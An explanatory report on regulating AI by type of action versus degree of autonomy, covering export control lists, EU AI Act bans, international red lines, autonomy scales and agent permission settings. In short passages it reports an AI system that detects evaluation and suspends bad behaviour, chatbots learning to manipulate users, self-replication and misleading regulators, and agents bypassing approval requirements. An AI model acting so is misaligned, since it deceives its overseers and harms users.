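# Restricting AI by type of action or by degree of autonomy

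## The two kinds of rule and how export control lists work

Rules can restrict what an artificial intelligence (AI) system does or how much it does without a person. For example, a company might let an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps using software tools, pay its suppliers. A regulator worried about fraud and runaway spending could restrict the type of action by banning transfers to unverified accounts, or restrict the agent's autonomy by requiring human approval for every transfer. Each rule would stop some bad payments, but not the same ones.

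Suppose a forged invoice fools the agent, and it starts a payment to an account that nobody has verified. The account rule forbids the payment even if the finance director reviews the invoice and approves it, whereas the approval rule permits the payment once she approves. Now suppose the agent pays a long-verified supplier the same bill forty times overnight, while nobody is awake to approve the payments. The account rule permits all forty, but the approval rule forbids them because nobody approved them.

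An *action-type rule* forbids or limits a category of action, effect or target, regardless of how much a human takes part. The account rule is an example. An *autonomy-graded rule* imposes duties or bans that get stricter as human involvement decreases. The approval rule is an example with only one step. A rule with more steps might let the agent draft payments freely, require a log and an hour's delay for payments a human can still cancel, and ban payments that no human sees. Each step is a *level of autonomy*, which sets which parts of a task the system does and which parts a human does.

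Each rule depends heavily on one word. A swindler can hold a verified account. A clerk who clicks yes on two hundred payments a minute gives *nominal approval*, which satisfies the wording of the rule without any real review.

Governments also restrict the item itself, such as a chip or a model above a certain size, which differs from both kinds of rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the office of the US Department of Commerce that licenses exports of civilian goods with military uses, defines a supercomputer as a system that can reach 100 petaflops (10^17 operations a second) at double precision, or 200 at single precision, within 41,600 cubic feet. This definition applies whatever the machine is used for, and even when it is idle. Similarly, a limit on model size would allow the payment agent, if built on a small enough model, to pay anyone, with or without a human involved.

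Few regulators have long experience of enforcing either kind of conduct rule on AI, but export control officials have worked on a related problem for decades. They too must choose between setting a threshold on a scale and describing a purpose, and exporters have had strong reasons to test the limits of their rules.

### Who writes a control list

A *control list* is an official list of goods, software and technology that nobody may export without a licence. Listing an item is milder than banning its export, because the exporter can apply for a licence. Officials consider the item, the buyer, the destination and the use, then grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions.

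Governments draft much of the text of export control lists together. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) is the shared list of 42 states that coordinate their controls on conventional arms and on "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. It binds exporters only once a state writes it into its own law. The European Union does this through an annex to its dual-use regulation. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) replaced the whole annex with a text that merges the Wassenaar list with those of three other supplier groups and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The act is 251 pages long and applies directly in every member state.

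In the United States, Congress gave the Bureau of Industry and Security its powers through the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (Cremean 2025, *AI Export Controls*). The Bureau's regulations contain the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a classification number.

Wassenaar members add entries to the control list by consensus, so one member can block an addition. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute reports that a Russian veto kept several proposed items off the list, and that a growing number of states and the EU then adopted those controls themselves. The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* confirms that the EU's 2025 list includes items that members of the international groups had not unanimously agreed to control. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential*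 (2026) reports that the next update, which the Commission announced in September 2026, adds some advanced computing chips.

### Inside an entry

A *parameter entry* covers an item when a measured value passes a stated number. For example, the Wassenaar list covers a shaped charge, an explosive formed to focus its blast, if it holds more than 90 grams of explosive and its casing is at least 75 millimetres across. A charge with 89 grams falls outside that entry, whatever its buyer intends.

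Some parameters need a formula. The EU list covers the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon. It catches any that use light of a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres. A machine at 193 nanometres or above needs a licence only if it can align a new pattern with an existing one to within 1.50 nanometres and its minimum resolvable feature size (MRF) is 45 nanometres or less, where

MRF = (wavelength × K) / numerical aperture, with K = 0.25.

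Numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens takes in. At 193 nanometres, the formula gives 35.7 nanometres for an aperture of 1.35, which is below the threshold, and 51.9 for an aperture of 0.93, which is above it, so the second machine is not controlled. The threshold corresponds to an aperture of about 1.07. In a factory, K varies with the process and the engineers' skill, but the list fixes it at 0.25, so an exporter and a licensing officer who start from the same data sheet must reach the same answer.

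A *function entry* covers an item based on what it does or what its makers designed it to do. The Wassenaar list covers detection systems "specially designed or modified" to detect or identify biological agents, chemical warfare agents or certain radioactive materials, but sets no numerical performance threshold. The drafters had to adjust this entry with two notes. The first exempts safety equipment whose design or function limits it to hazards specific to civil industries such as mining and farming. The second restores control over equipment that has proved effective against the agents in question, even if a mine or a farm uses it.

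Many entries mix the two forms. One EU entry covers equipment "designed for" laying down an insulating layer without voids, and also gives numbers for the layer's electrical properties and for the width and proportions of the gap it fills.

Function entries rely heavily on the phrase *specially designed*, which the Bureau of Industry and Security defines as a sequence of steps. An item is specially designed if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for achieving the performance, characteristics or functions in the entry. A part, accessory or piece of software also qualifies if it is for use in or with a listed item. The definition then releases some parts, accessories and software. It releases screws and washers, as well as any part with the same function, performance and essentially the same form as one already in production for an uncontrolled product. It also releases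 a part that its maker developed for general purposes, but only if documents from the time of development show this. Complete products have no separate list of releases. The Bureau's *Specially Designed FAQs* explain that the "peculiarly responsible" test determines whether or not they are specially designed.

Whether an item is "specially designed" depends on the properties that resulted from its development, not on its possible misuse. The Bureau's example is a garage door opener, which sends a coded signal that makes another device act and which someone could wire to a bomb. The entry for equipment specially designed to set off explosive charges does not cover it, because its short range and simple coding are not what such equipment needs. The entry would cover a transmitter with longer range, interference-proof coding and signals specific to blasting caps.

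The term *required* applies the same idea to know-how and software. In the Bureau's example, a product needs a licence if it runs at 400 megahertz or more. A product made with production technologies A, B and C runs at 399 megahertz at most, and adding D and E takes it past 400. Only D and E are "required", so only they need a licence. They still need one when a factory uses them to make an uncontrolled product.

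An *end-use control* requires a licence because of how an item will be used or who will use it, whether or not the item is on a list. EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, the EU's summary of its own law, names chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, military use in countries under an arms embargo, and surveillance technology likely to be used for internal repression.

The US government extended this technique to AI computing in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide a significant volume of computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or have a parent headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.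 If the data centre takes on such customers later, the duty arises then. Commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products and videos for users, are exempt, so a data centre can use the chips to rank videos for a Chinese firm without this licence but not to train a large model for it.

### What carries over to AI

A parameter entry resembles an autonomy threshold because both set a cutoff on a scale. Someone must choose the scale and the cutoff, and regulated parties will then cluster just below it. The lists also contain a rough autonomy threshold. The Bureau's definition of a robot excludes mechanical arms that only a human operator can steer, by hand or remotely, and machines that just repeat a mechanically fixed sequence.

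A rule graded by autonomy has to measure either what a system can do or how it is set to operate. For missiles and drones, the Bureau measures capability. It defines "range" as the greatest distance the design allows on a full tank, disregarding operating restrictions and the limits of data links, so a drone that could fly 400 kilometres has a range of 400 even if its owner never sends it beyond 50. The same choice arises for a payment agent that could pay by itself but has a setting that makes it wait for a human's click. A regulator could grade the agent by that setting, but the operator can change it in a second. Grading by capability would put every competent agent at the top of the scale, including those that wait for human approval, which defeats the purpose of grading.

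An autonomy threshold resembles a parameter entry on a control list, but autonomy is harder to measure. Instruments can measure a parameter in units such as megahertz or grams, while a level of autonomy is a rank, and two competent people can rank the same system differently. Parameter entries therefore show how well a threshold works when the quantity is easy to measure, and an autonomy threshold should usually work less well.

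Function entries and end-use controls resemble action-type rules because all of them depend on purpose or effect. End-use controls are the more similar of the two because, like the account rule, they concern what somebody does with an item, whereas a function entry concerns what the item was developed for. However, a licensing officer must predict the use before the item ships, while an auditor of the payment agent can review what the agent has already done.

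The largest difference is that control lists govern transfers of items across borders, while the two AI rules govern conduct. A shipment of machine tools is a single event with a seller, a buyer and a customs declaration, whereas the payment agent may act thousands of times a day inside one company without an official being involved. An exporter's main duty applies at transfer, but a conduct rule binds whoever runs the agent for as long as it runs. The American data-centre rule is closer to a conduct rule because it attaches a duty to a service that continues after the chips have arrived.

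Export controls are harder to enforce on software than on physical goods. Kolja Brockmann, writing for SIPRI on how the lists apply to AI, notes that algorithms, training data and models almost always move as intangible transfers, which authorities find much harder to detect. Proving a violation can take specialised audits with digital forensics, much as it would under a conduct rule. Brockmann also finds that basic machine-learning algorithms have too many uses to count as "required" for any one controlled item, and that the lists generally exempt material in the public domain. One of his proposals is that states could name the uses of AI that trigger a licence, such as integration into fully autonomous weapons, which would write a level of autonomy into an end-use control.

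### Three tests for a rule

*Verifiability* is how reliably an outsider can establish whether a party has kept a rule, and how expensive and intrusive the check is. For the account rule, an auditor can compare the bank's payment records with the register of verified accounts without examining the agent's software. Checking the approval rule also requires a record of who approved what, and even a perfect log of clicks would not show whether anyone read the invoices. Entries on the export control lists vary in a similar way. An inspector can weigh an explosive charge, but the evidence that a part was designed for general use is in its maker's files.

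*Evasion resistance* is how much a regulated party must give up to escape a rule while still getting what the rule is meant to prevent. In the 400-megahertz example, a manufacturer who stops at 399 gives up a quarter of one per cent of the speed, so that threshold has very little resistance. The lithography threshold is harder to escape by changing the lens. A maker whose machine has an aperture of 1.35 would have to go below 1.07, which would make its finest features about a quarter larger. A threshold's resistance thus depends on where existing products fall relative to it, as well as on how well it was drafted. Escaping the approval rule may cost one clerk's wages. Escaping the account rule takes a verified account in a willing accomplice's name, and the cost of that depends on how thoroughly the bank checks.

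*Durability* is how long a rule keeps covering what its writers intended, and little else, before they must rewrite it. A rule can fail by missing new dangers or by covering ordinary things. The American definition of a supercomputer will cover more and more ordinary computer rooms as improving chips let them fit 100 petaflops into 41,600 cubic feet. The approval rule becomes harder to apply as the agent does more. A person can review twenty payments a day, but when the agent makes twenty thousand, the company must either slow it down or let the approvals become nominal. List-writers constantly revise their lists to keep them current. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), its members updated their lists again that year to take account of "technological change and market trends", almost thirty years after they adopted the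 first ones.

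## Writing a ban on an action, effect or target

The drafter of an action-type rule must decide who has to obey it, which act it forbids, whom it protects, whether intent matters, whether someone must already have been harmed, and what the exceptions are. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law on AI in all sectors, contains ten such bans, eight of which have applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) takes more than 130 pages to explain those eight. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over how the bans are interpreted.

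The first two bans cover AI systems that harmfully manipulate people or exploit the vulnerabilities of particular groups. Two more cover social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, and predictions that someone will commit a crime based only on a profile or personality traits. The other four forbid building face-recognition databases by indiscriminate scraping, inferring emotions at work or in education, sorting people by biometric data to infer traits such as race or religion, and using live biometric identification in public places for law enforcement.

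Human involvement makes little difference to most of these bans. An employer who uses software to infer workers' emotions breaks the law even if a manager reviews every result. The ban on crime prediction comes closest to restricting AI by its degree of autonomy, because it exempts software that supports a human assessment. However, that assessment must rest on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime, so an officer's approval of a prediction based only on a personality profile would not be enough.

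### One ban, element by element

The manipulation ban in Article 5(1)(a) applies to systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The purpose or effect of the techniques must be to materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The resulting decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to cause it. An authority has to establish every element and a plausible causal link from the technique to the decision to the harm.

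One of the Commission's examples is a chatbot meant to help people live healthily. It exploits some users' weaknesses to push them to exercise without rest or water, which could cause a heart attack.

The ban applies to both the *provider*, which develops a system and markets it under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses a system under its own authority. If a gym offers the chatbot to its members, the gym is a deployer, the chatbot's maker is the provider, and the gym's employees are neither. The definition of a deployer also excludes people who use AI for purely personal purposes, but the European Commission does not count criminal activity as purely personal. Article 5 also applies to providers of open-source systems. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, or to research and testing before a system reaches the market.

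Nobody may place such a system on the market, put it into service or use it. An authority can therefore act against the chatbot's maker before anyone uses the app. By contrast, the ban on live biometric identification covers only use, so a company may still sell the technology.

The ban forbids the use of certain techniques, including subliminal and deceptive ones. Subliminal techniques include images that flash by too quickly to notice, and deceptive ones include a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to run a scam. The Commission also lists a system that learns to recognise when it is being evaluated and suspends its bad behaviour until the evaluation ends. Ordinary false statements by a chatbot generally do not count if the company has warned users and built in safeguards, and the chatbot is not used in a sensitive field such as health or elections.

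The manipulation ban protects everyone, including third parties whom a manipulated user then hurts. Other bans in Article 5 protect narrower groups. The second ban protects people who are vulnerable because of age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and the emotion ban protects people in certain places. An online music service may infer a listener's mood to choose songs, but the listener's employer may not infer it at the office. Some rules in weapons law also depend on the target, such as the ban on attacking civilians.

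The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation covers both systems intended to change behaviour and systems that merely have this effect. The original proposal covered only the first kind, and a later amendment added the second, according to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank. The amendment matters for machine learning because a system can learn to manipulate people from its training data, or from getting better ratings from its trainers when it does so. The maker of a chatbot that manipulates users into skipping rest days can therefore break the law without intending that effect.

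But the text still includes the word "purposefully", which the Commission reads as describing the technique rather than anyone's state of mind. The Commission also excuses "merely incidental" manipulation if the provider has taken appropriate precautions. Outsiders can't easily tell incidental manipulation from learned manipulation, so many cases will probably depend on the provider's record of precautions.

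The harm must be significant, but it only has to be likely. Authorities should consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. A heart attack counts as significant, but bruises usually do not. Psychological harm is harder to assess because it can build up slowly and, as the Commission concedes, is difficult to measure. The harm must also be reasonably foreseeable, so the provider is not responsible if a user becomes depressed because of events in their life that the provider could not have known about.

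Several kinds of influence remain lawful. Advertising is not manipulative in itself, and a language app may use subliminal techniques if it is open about them and the learner freely agrees. Therapists may also use them if they have explicit consent and follow medical standards. The Commission also says that all the bans should be read narrowly, because violating them interferes most with other people's freedom and carries the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

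The manipulation ban covers many kinds of conduct, but violations are hard to prove. An inspector can weigh an explosive charge, but one who suspects a chatbot of manipulation needs evidence about its design, its users' decisions and what happened to those users afterwards.

### The ban on nudification apps

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the two newest bans to the Act in July 2026, and they have applied since 2 December 2026. One concerns AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The other concerns "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. This second ban covers realistic images, video or audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit and informed consent.

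This definition does not require an authority to prove harm to the person in the picture, because the lawmakers treated such material as abuse in itself. The authority can check most of the elements by looking at the picture and asking that person whether they agreed. The nudification ban is therefore much easier to verify than the manipulation ban, but it covers far less.

General image generators were harder to deal with because they can produce such pictures even though nobody built them for it. Under the regulation, a provider breaks the law if its system is intended to produce the forbidden material. It also does so if the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result that needs no significant technical modification. A deployer breaks the law only if it uses a system in order to make such material.

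A company that advertises an app for undressing people in photographs fails the first test. A company whose general image generator has no filters and will do this on request fails the second. If a customer retrains a third company's model to defeat its up-to-date filters, the customer has broken the ban, but the company has probably complied. A designer who uses the unfiltered generator to make concert posters has not broken the ban, because the ban on use does not cover lawful purposes or accidents.

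Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently less likely. The required standard will rise as filters improve, without new legislation, which should help the ban last. However, a provider cannot tell from the text alone whether its filters are good enough. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* announced draft guidelines on the day the ban took effect, with comments open until 8 January 2027, so companies must already comply while the guidelines are unfinished.

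The ban exempts cartoonish figures, virtual fitting rooms where no intimate parts show, and edits to an existing intimate picture that change only the background or brightness. Doctors may also generate anatomical images of a patient who cannot consent, for instance in an emergency. Without these exceptions, the basic definition could have covered legitimate activities. The Wassenaar drafters similarly had to exempt safety equipment for mines and farms.

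### What the amendment shows about a closed list

Fake nudes were already a well-known danger when the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, but none of the eight original bans clearly covered them. The manipulation ban applies only when a person's decision is distorted, and someone can alter a person's photograph without that person making any decision.

The Commission's first proposal for the 2026 amendments did not change the list of bans, the Future of Privacy Forum notes. Users of Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, then produced non-consensual nudes that caused worldwide outrage, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026). Members of the European Parliament proposed the new ban in March 2026, according to the Parliament's press release *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The ban took effect that December, which is fast for EU legislation but too late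 to prevent the harm to victims of the Grok episode.

EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by a network of European digital rights groups, criticises the new bans as rushed and says they came through the wrong process, since Article 112 of the Act already provides for a regular review of the list. That review would have allowed more careful drafting, but it can only recommend a new ban, which Parliament and the member states' governments would still have had to pass. In 2026 they happened to be considering a bill on the AI Act already, but a ban on the next unlisted harm may have to wait for another such bill.

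EDRi also points out that companies can still export systems that the EU prohibits at home. Export control lists, by contrast, restrict what leaves a country but usually don't restrict what people do with the same item inside it.

### International red lines

Several groups have proposed worldwide bans, usually called "red lines". In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, issued a statement in Beijing that listed five. In September 2025 the Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched during the UN General Assembly, asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. The call does not settle on a list, but its organisers give examples.

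These proposals mix rules against types of action with rules that restrict autonomy. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether a genuine human decision would make the conduct permissible. If it would, the rule restricts autonomy.

| Proposed red line | Proposal | Would a human decision make it permissible? |
|---|---|---|
| AI copies or improves itself without explicit human approval and assistance | Beijing | Yes |
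| AI unduly increases its own power and influence | Beijing | No |
| AI substantially helps people design weapons of mass destruction | Beijing | No |
| AI autonomously carries out cyberattacks that cause serious losses | Beijing | Yes |
| AI consistently misleads its designers or regulators about its dangers | Beijing | No |
| AI makes nuclear launch decisions | Global Call | Yes |
| AI weapons kill people without meaningful human control | Global Call | Yes |
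| Governments or companies use AI for mass surveillance or social scoring | Global Call | No |
| AI poses as a human without disclosing what it is | Global Call | No |

"Yes" means only that the proposed line would no longer apply. A cyberattack directed by a person is still a crime in most countries, but the Beijing line doesn't cover it because of the word "autonomously". Without that word, the line would ban the action regardless of autonomy, including attacks in which a criminal approves each step.

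The Beijing line on cyberattacks also requires that no system "be able to" carry out such attacks. It restricts capability, whereas Article 5 mostly restricts what companies sell and what people do. A system that could break into a bank but never has would cross the Beijing line. Governments would need to test what models can do and decide how to treat those that need the same skill for defensive work.

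### A company's own bans

AI companies also write action-type rules, and EU law pushes them to. A provider often cannot know where customers will use its product. For example, the maker of a general-purpose system that can infer emotions may not know whether a customer uses that feature in a game or in a call centre. The European Commission therefore expects providers to exclude banned uses in their terms of use and to act when they learn of a violation.

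Anthropic's usage policy for its Claude models is an example. The version that took effect in September 2025 forbids customers to use the models for developing weapons, breaking into computer systems and many other purposes. Most of these bans apply however closely a person supervises the model. The policy also limits autonomy in certain high-risk fields, such as law and health care, where a qualified professional must review Claude's advice before it reaches consumers.

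Anthropic cannot fine anyone, but it can suspend or close an account. It can also detect violations more easily than a public authority can, because the requests pass through its own systems. But the company decides what the rule means, can rewrite it at any time, and loses a paying customer each time it closes an account. A banned user can also switch to a competitor or run an open model on their own computer.

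### When the same act can be lawful or harmful

Suppose a security tester hired by a hospital scans its network, finds a server with an old flaw, gets in and copies a file to prove it. Someone stealing patient records might type the same commands, and nobody could tell from the commands alone which of the two had the hospital's permission. A ban defined only by the act of breaking into computers would therefore outlaw the test and make hospitals less safe. Export officials had the same problem with their entry on "intrusion software".

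One answer is to require *authorisation*. Anthropic's policy allows a customer to look for vulnerabilities with the consent of the system's owner. Article 5 sets much stricter requirements for live biometric identification by the police, who may use it only for a few purposes, such as finding missing persons or preventing a terrorist attack. They generally need prior approval from a judge or an independent authority, and must assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system. Authorisation is relatively easy to verify afterwards because it leaves a dated document that an auditor can compare with what happened. It is harder for an AI model to verify during a conversation, because anyone can type that the owner has agreed.

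Drafters can also make the ban depend on *purpose*. The Commission accepts AI systems that train employees by sending them fake phishing messages, even though the messages are designed to deceive. The European Union also allows testers to try to make a system produce forbidden sexual material where national law gives them a defence, because nobody can check the safeguards otherwise. Purpose separates good conduct from bad more precisely than a document does, but it is harder to observe, so investigators have to infer it from circumstances such as who received the messages and whether anyone kept the captured passwords.

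The remaining option is to write exceptions for whole categories of use. For example, employers may infer workers' emotions for medical or safety reasons. An exception spares honest users from explaining themselves each time, but it also encourages people to relabel banned uses as permitted ones. A haulage company that wants to monitor its drivers' moods could, for instance, call the product a safety system.

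### The case for and against

The best argument for action-type rules is that they name the harm, so they can work where human involvement is no protection. With fake nudes, for example, a person usually asks for the picture, chooses the victim and approves the result, so the abuse would satisfy a rule that required human approval. Action-type rules can also outlast changes in technology. The nudification ban does not mention any type of model or amount of computing power, so it will apply to next year's image generators as it does to today's.

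The main argument against these bans is that they miss any harm that nobody thought to list. Drafters can respond with broader wording, as in the manipulation ban, but then authorities must prove vague elements such as "significant harm", and companies cannot easily tell what is forbidden. Narrow wording, as in the nudification ban, is clearer but leaves more out, and it makes it easier to split a forbidden task into pieces that each look innocent.

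Unlisted harms may become more common as AI agents take on more varied work, because an agent can cause damage in ways that have no name yet. For example, a payment agent that pays a supplier forty times overnight does not manipulate anyone, infer emotions or identify faces, and it breaks none of the ten bans in Article 5.

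## Writing a rule graded by autonomy

A rule graded by autonomy could stop the forty overnight payments even if nobody had foreseen them, because it covers whatever the agent does unsupervised. To write one, a drafter needs a scale of autonomy and a duty for each level.

The scale must specify which parts of a task the machine does and which a human does. Paying invoices, for example, involves reading them, choosing which to pay, sending the money and checking the bank statement, and a company can automate any one of these without the others. The scale must also specify who has to notice and correct a failure. An agent whose mistakes a clerk must catch is less autonomous than one that has to catch its own, even if both send money without asking. The scale must also include the operating conditions, such as payments under £500 to existing suppliers, because an agent that handles those well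 may fail on a foreign invoice.

### Ten levels, then six

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT published the best-known early scale in 1978, in a report on remotely operated undersea vehicles. Slightly simplified, it has these ten levels:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out a job only after the human has planned all of it |
| 2 | Helps to work out the options |
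| 3 | Suggests one option |
| 4 | Selects an action, which the human may or may not carry out |
| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out if the human approves |
| 6 | Selects an action, tells the human in time to stop it, then acts |
| 7 | Does the whole job, then always reports to the human |
| 8 | Does the whole job and reports only if the human asks |
| 9 | Does the whole job and reports only if it decides the human should know |
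| 10 | Decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to report it |

For a regulator, the most important step is probably from level 5, where the system needs a person's approval to act, to level 6, where it acts unless a person objects. If the clerk has gone home, a payment agent at level 6 will make every pending payment, while one at level 5 will make none.

The scale describes a single decision, but most jobs involve several. In 2000 Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens divided a task into gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting, and gave each stage its own level. A payment agent could then have a high level for reading invoices and a low one for sending money.

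Neither version says much about failures or operating conditions. The driving scale J3016, which the engineering body SAE International first published in 2014, covers both. It uses three concepts:

- The *dynamic driving task* is steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to what happens there. Choosing the destination is not part of it.
- The *fallback* is what must happen when the system fails or reaches its limits. Someone or something has to take over the driving or bring the car to a safe stop.
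- The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions for which the makers designed the feature, such as motorways in dry weather.

| Level | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road | Handles the fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
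| 3 | System | System | Driver, when the system asks | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever a human could drive |

A level 2 car and a level 3 car may drive in exactly the same way. They differ in whether the driver has to watch the road, which a bystander can't see. Levels 4 and 5 differ only in the conditions under which the car can drive itself.

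J3016 grades features, not whole cars, so one car can have a level 3 feature for motorways and a level 2 feature for town. The level also depends on what the maker designed the feature to do, which is how Tesla could tell Californian regulators that its software for steering through city streets was only level 2.

SAE wrote J3016 as a description rather than a law. Lawmakers still find it useful because responsibility for watching the road and responsibility for the fallback each pass from the driver to the system at a definite level. The weakest level is 3, where a driver who has been free to stop watching must take over when the system signals.

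### Five levels for AI agents

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade an agent by the role it leaves to its user. They imagine asking one agent, with the same model, tools and computer throughout, to explain how generative AI has affected the American economy.

At level 1 the user is an *operator*, who plans and does the research while the agent suggests searches and summarises reports on demand. At level 2 the user is a *collaborator*, who divides the work with the agent and can take over any part at any time. At level 3 the user is a *consultant*, whom the agent asks for advice. The user can pause the agent and request changes but may have no way to take over. At level 4 the user is an *approver*, and the agent turns to them only when it gets stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. At level 5 the user is an *observer*, who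 can read the log and switch the agent off but cannot otherwise affect its work.

In this scheme, "user" covers AI systems as well as people, so a company could have a second AI agent approve the first one's payments and still be at level 4. A regulator who borrowed the scale would have to specify that the approver be human.

Feng and colleagues also propose *autonomy certificates*. A developer would give a working copy of its agent to an outside body, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, along with evidence that the agent stays at or below a certain level. The body would run its own tests and issue a certificate stating the highest level at which the agent may operate. The certificate would cover only one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment, so the developer would have to renew it after changing any of them. Renewal could be quicker for minor changes, but the certifier's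 definition of "minor" would matter a lot to a company that updates its agent every week.

The proposal determines an agent's level with an *assisted evaluation*. The testers set a pass mark and let the agent attempt a set of tasks alone. If it passes, it is at level 5. If it fails, they repeat the test with a person who gives approvals, then with one who also gives advice, and so on until it passes. For example, if the pass mark is 80%, an agent that completes 60% of the tasks alone and 85% with someone to approve its actions is at level 4.

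This test measures how much help an agent needs, not how much control its user has. An agent can get a low level because it is too weak to do the work alone, or because it is strong but its settings make it wait for approval, so it stalls when nobody answers. If the developer gives the weak agent a better model, its level rises even though nobody has changed its settings. Before certifying a maximum level, a regulator would also want to know whether the agent ever goes ahead without required approval.

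### Attaching liability to the levels

A scale becomes a rule only when each level has a legal consequence. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface, uses liability for harm as the consequence. Users would bear most of the liability at the lower of five levels, and developers would bear more at the higher ones, where users have less control. For example, if a clerk approved all forty payments, the clerk's employer would probably bear the loss. The agent's maker would bear more of it if the maker had sold the agent as needing no supervision.

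The brief is inconsistent about level 3. In its summary, responsibility starts to move towards developers at that level, but in its main text, users remain liable up to and including level 3. An insurer pricing a policy for a level 3 agent would need to know which version applies.

Interface takes its model from British law on self-driving vehicles, under which the person in the driving seat is not responsible for how the car drives itself. Interface describes that law as based on levels of autonomy, although the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 relies mainly on a single threshold: whether the vehicle can travel safely and legally with nobody controlling it or monitoring it in order to intervene. The government must also authorise the vehicle. As Interface acknowledges, no comparable authorisation exists for AI agents, so their users have no official assurance of safety and must choose more carefully.

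Shifting liability to developers gives them a reason to build in better controls, but if less control always meant less liability, a company could protect itself by no longer supervising its agent. Interface would therefore leave users with some liability even at level 5. Developers, for their part, might be tempted to add a confirmation button that nobody reads so that liability stays with the customer.

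### What a system can do and what it may do

In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), Zheng, Dong and colleagues, who work at the oil company ExxonMobil, grade AI agents there on two separate scales. *Capability*, what an agent is technically able to do, runs from C1 to C5. *Allowed autonomy*, what the company permits it to do, runs from A1 to A5.

At A1 a human calls on the agent for one small task at a time. At A2 the agent gives advice but does not act. At A3 it acts under supervision, at A4 it pursues a goal without anyone supervising the individual steps, and at A5 it runs an operation within policies that humans set in advance. An agent's capability limits its autonomy, so a C3 agent can have at most A3. Reviewers then choose a level at which the risk is acceptable, based on the possible damage and whether anyone could undo it. If even A1 is too risky, the company must redesign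 the system.

An agent's permission can change while its capability stays the same. For example, an online shop has charged some customers tax twice, and a developer asks a coding agent to fix the problem. The agent is able to correct the code, test it and amend 3,000 past orders in the live database. Zheng and colleagues would probably rate it C4, the level where they place advanced coding agents.

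| Permission setting | What happens | Allowed autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Read files only | The agent drafts a correction, and the developer enters it and amends the orders | A2 |
| Ask before every edit and command | The agent does the work but waits for a click at each step, including before it touches the orders | A3 |
| Never ask | The agent corrects the code and amends the orders while the developer is asleep | A4 |

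The same settings are harder to classify using the five user roles. An agent that asks before every command resembles level 1 because it does nothing without approval, but it also resembles level 3 because it makes the plan. Two careful inspectors could disagree about its level, but they would easily agree on whether it can write to the live database without asking. Rules would therefore be easier to apply if they named the permissions for each level.

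Suppose the developer instead turns off all the prompts but confines the agent to a *sandbox*, an isolated copy of the system with no access to the real orders. Nobody supervises the agent, just as under the "never ask" setting, but its mistakes can't reach a customer. A rule based only on human involvement would treat the two cases alike. Zheng and colleagues avoid this by allowing unapproved actions at A3 if someone can reverse them or limit the damage in other ways. A change to stored code usually qualifies, but a command to a chemical plant does not. Their scale therefore depends partly on the type of action.

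Permission is usually a better basis for a conduct rule than capability, because the operator chooses what to permit and can be held responsible for that choice. Capability still matters if the permission settings might fail. An agent that can get around its restrictions needs stronger ones than an agent that can't, even if both are given the same permissions.

### How much autonomy people give their agents

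Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks for permission by default before it runs a command or changes a file. Users can also put it in a sandbox or turn off the prompts. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, repeatedly approving actions leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of their sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Part of the increase may reflect people changing a default setting they never liked.

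The study also measured how long the agent worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one stretch of work in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. A regulator may care most about these rare, long stretches.

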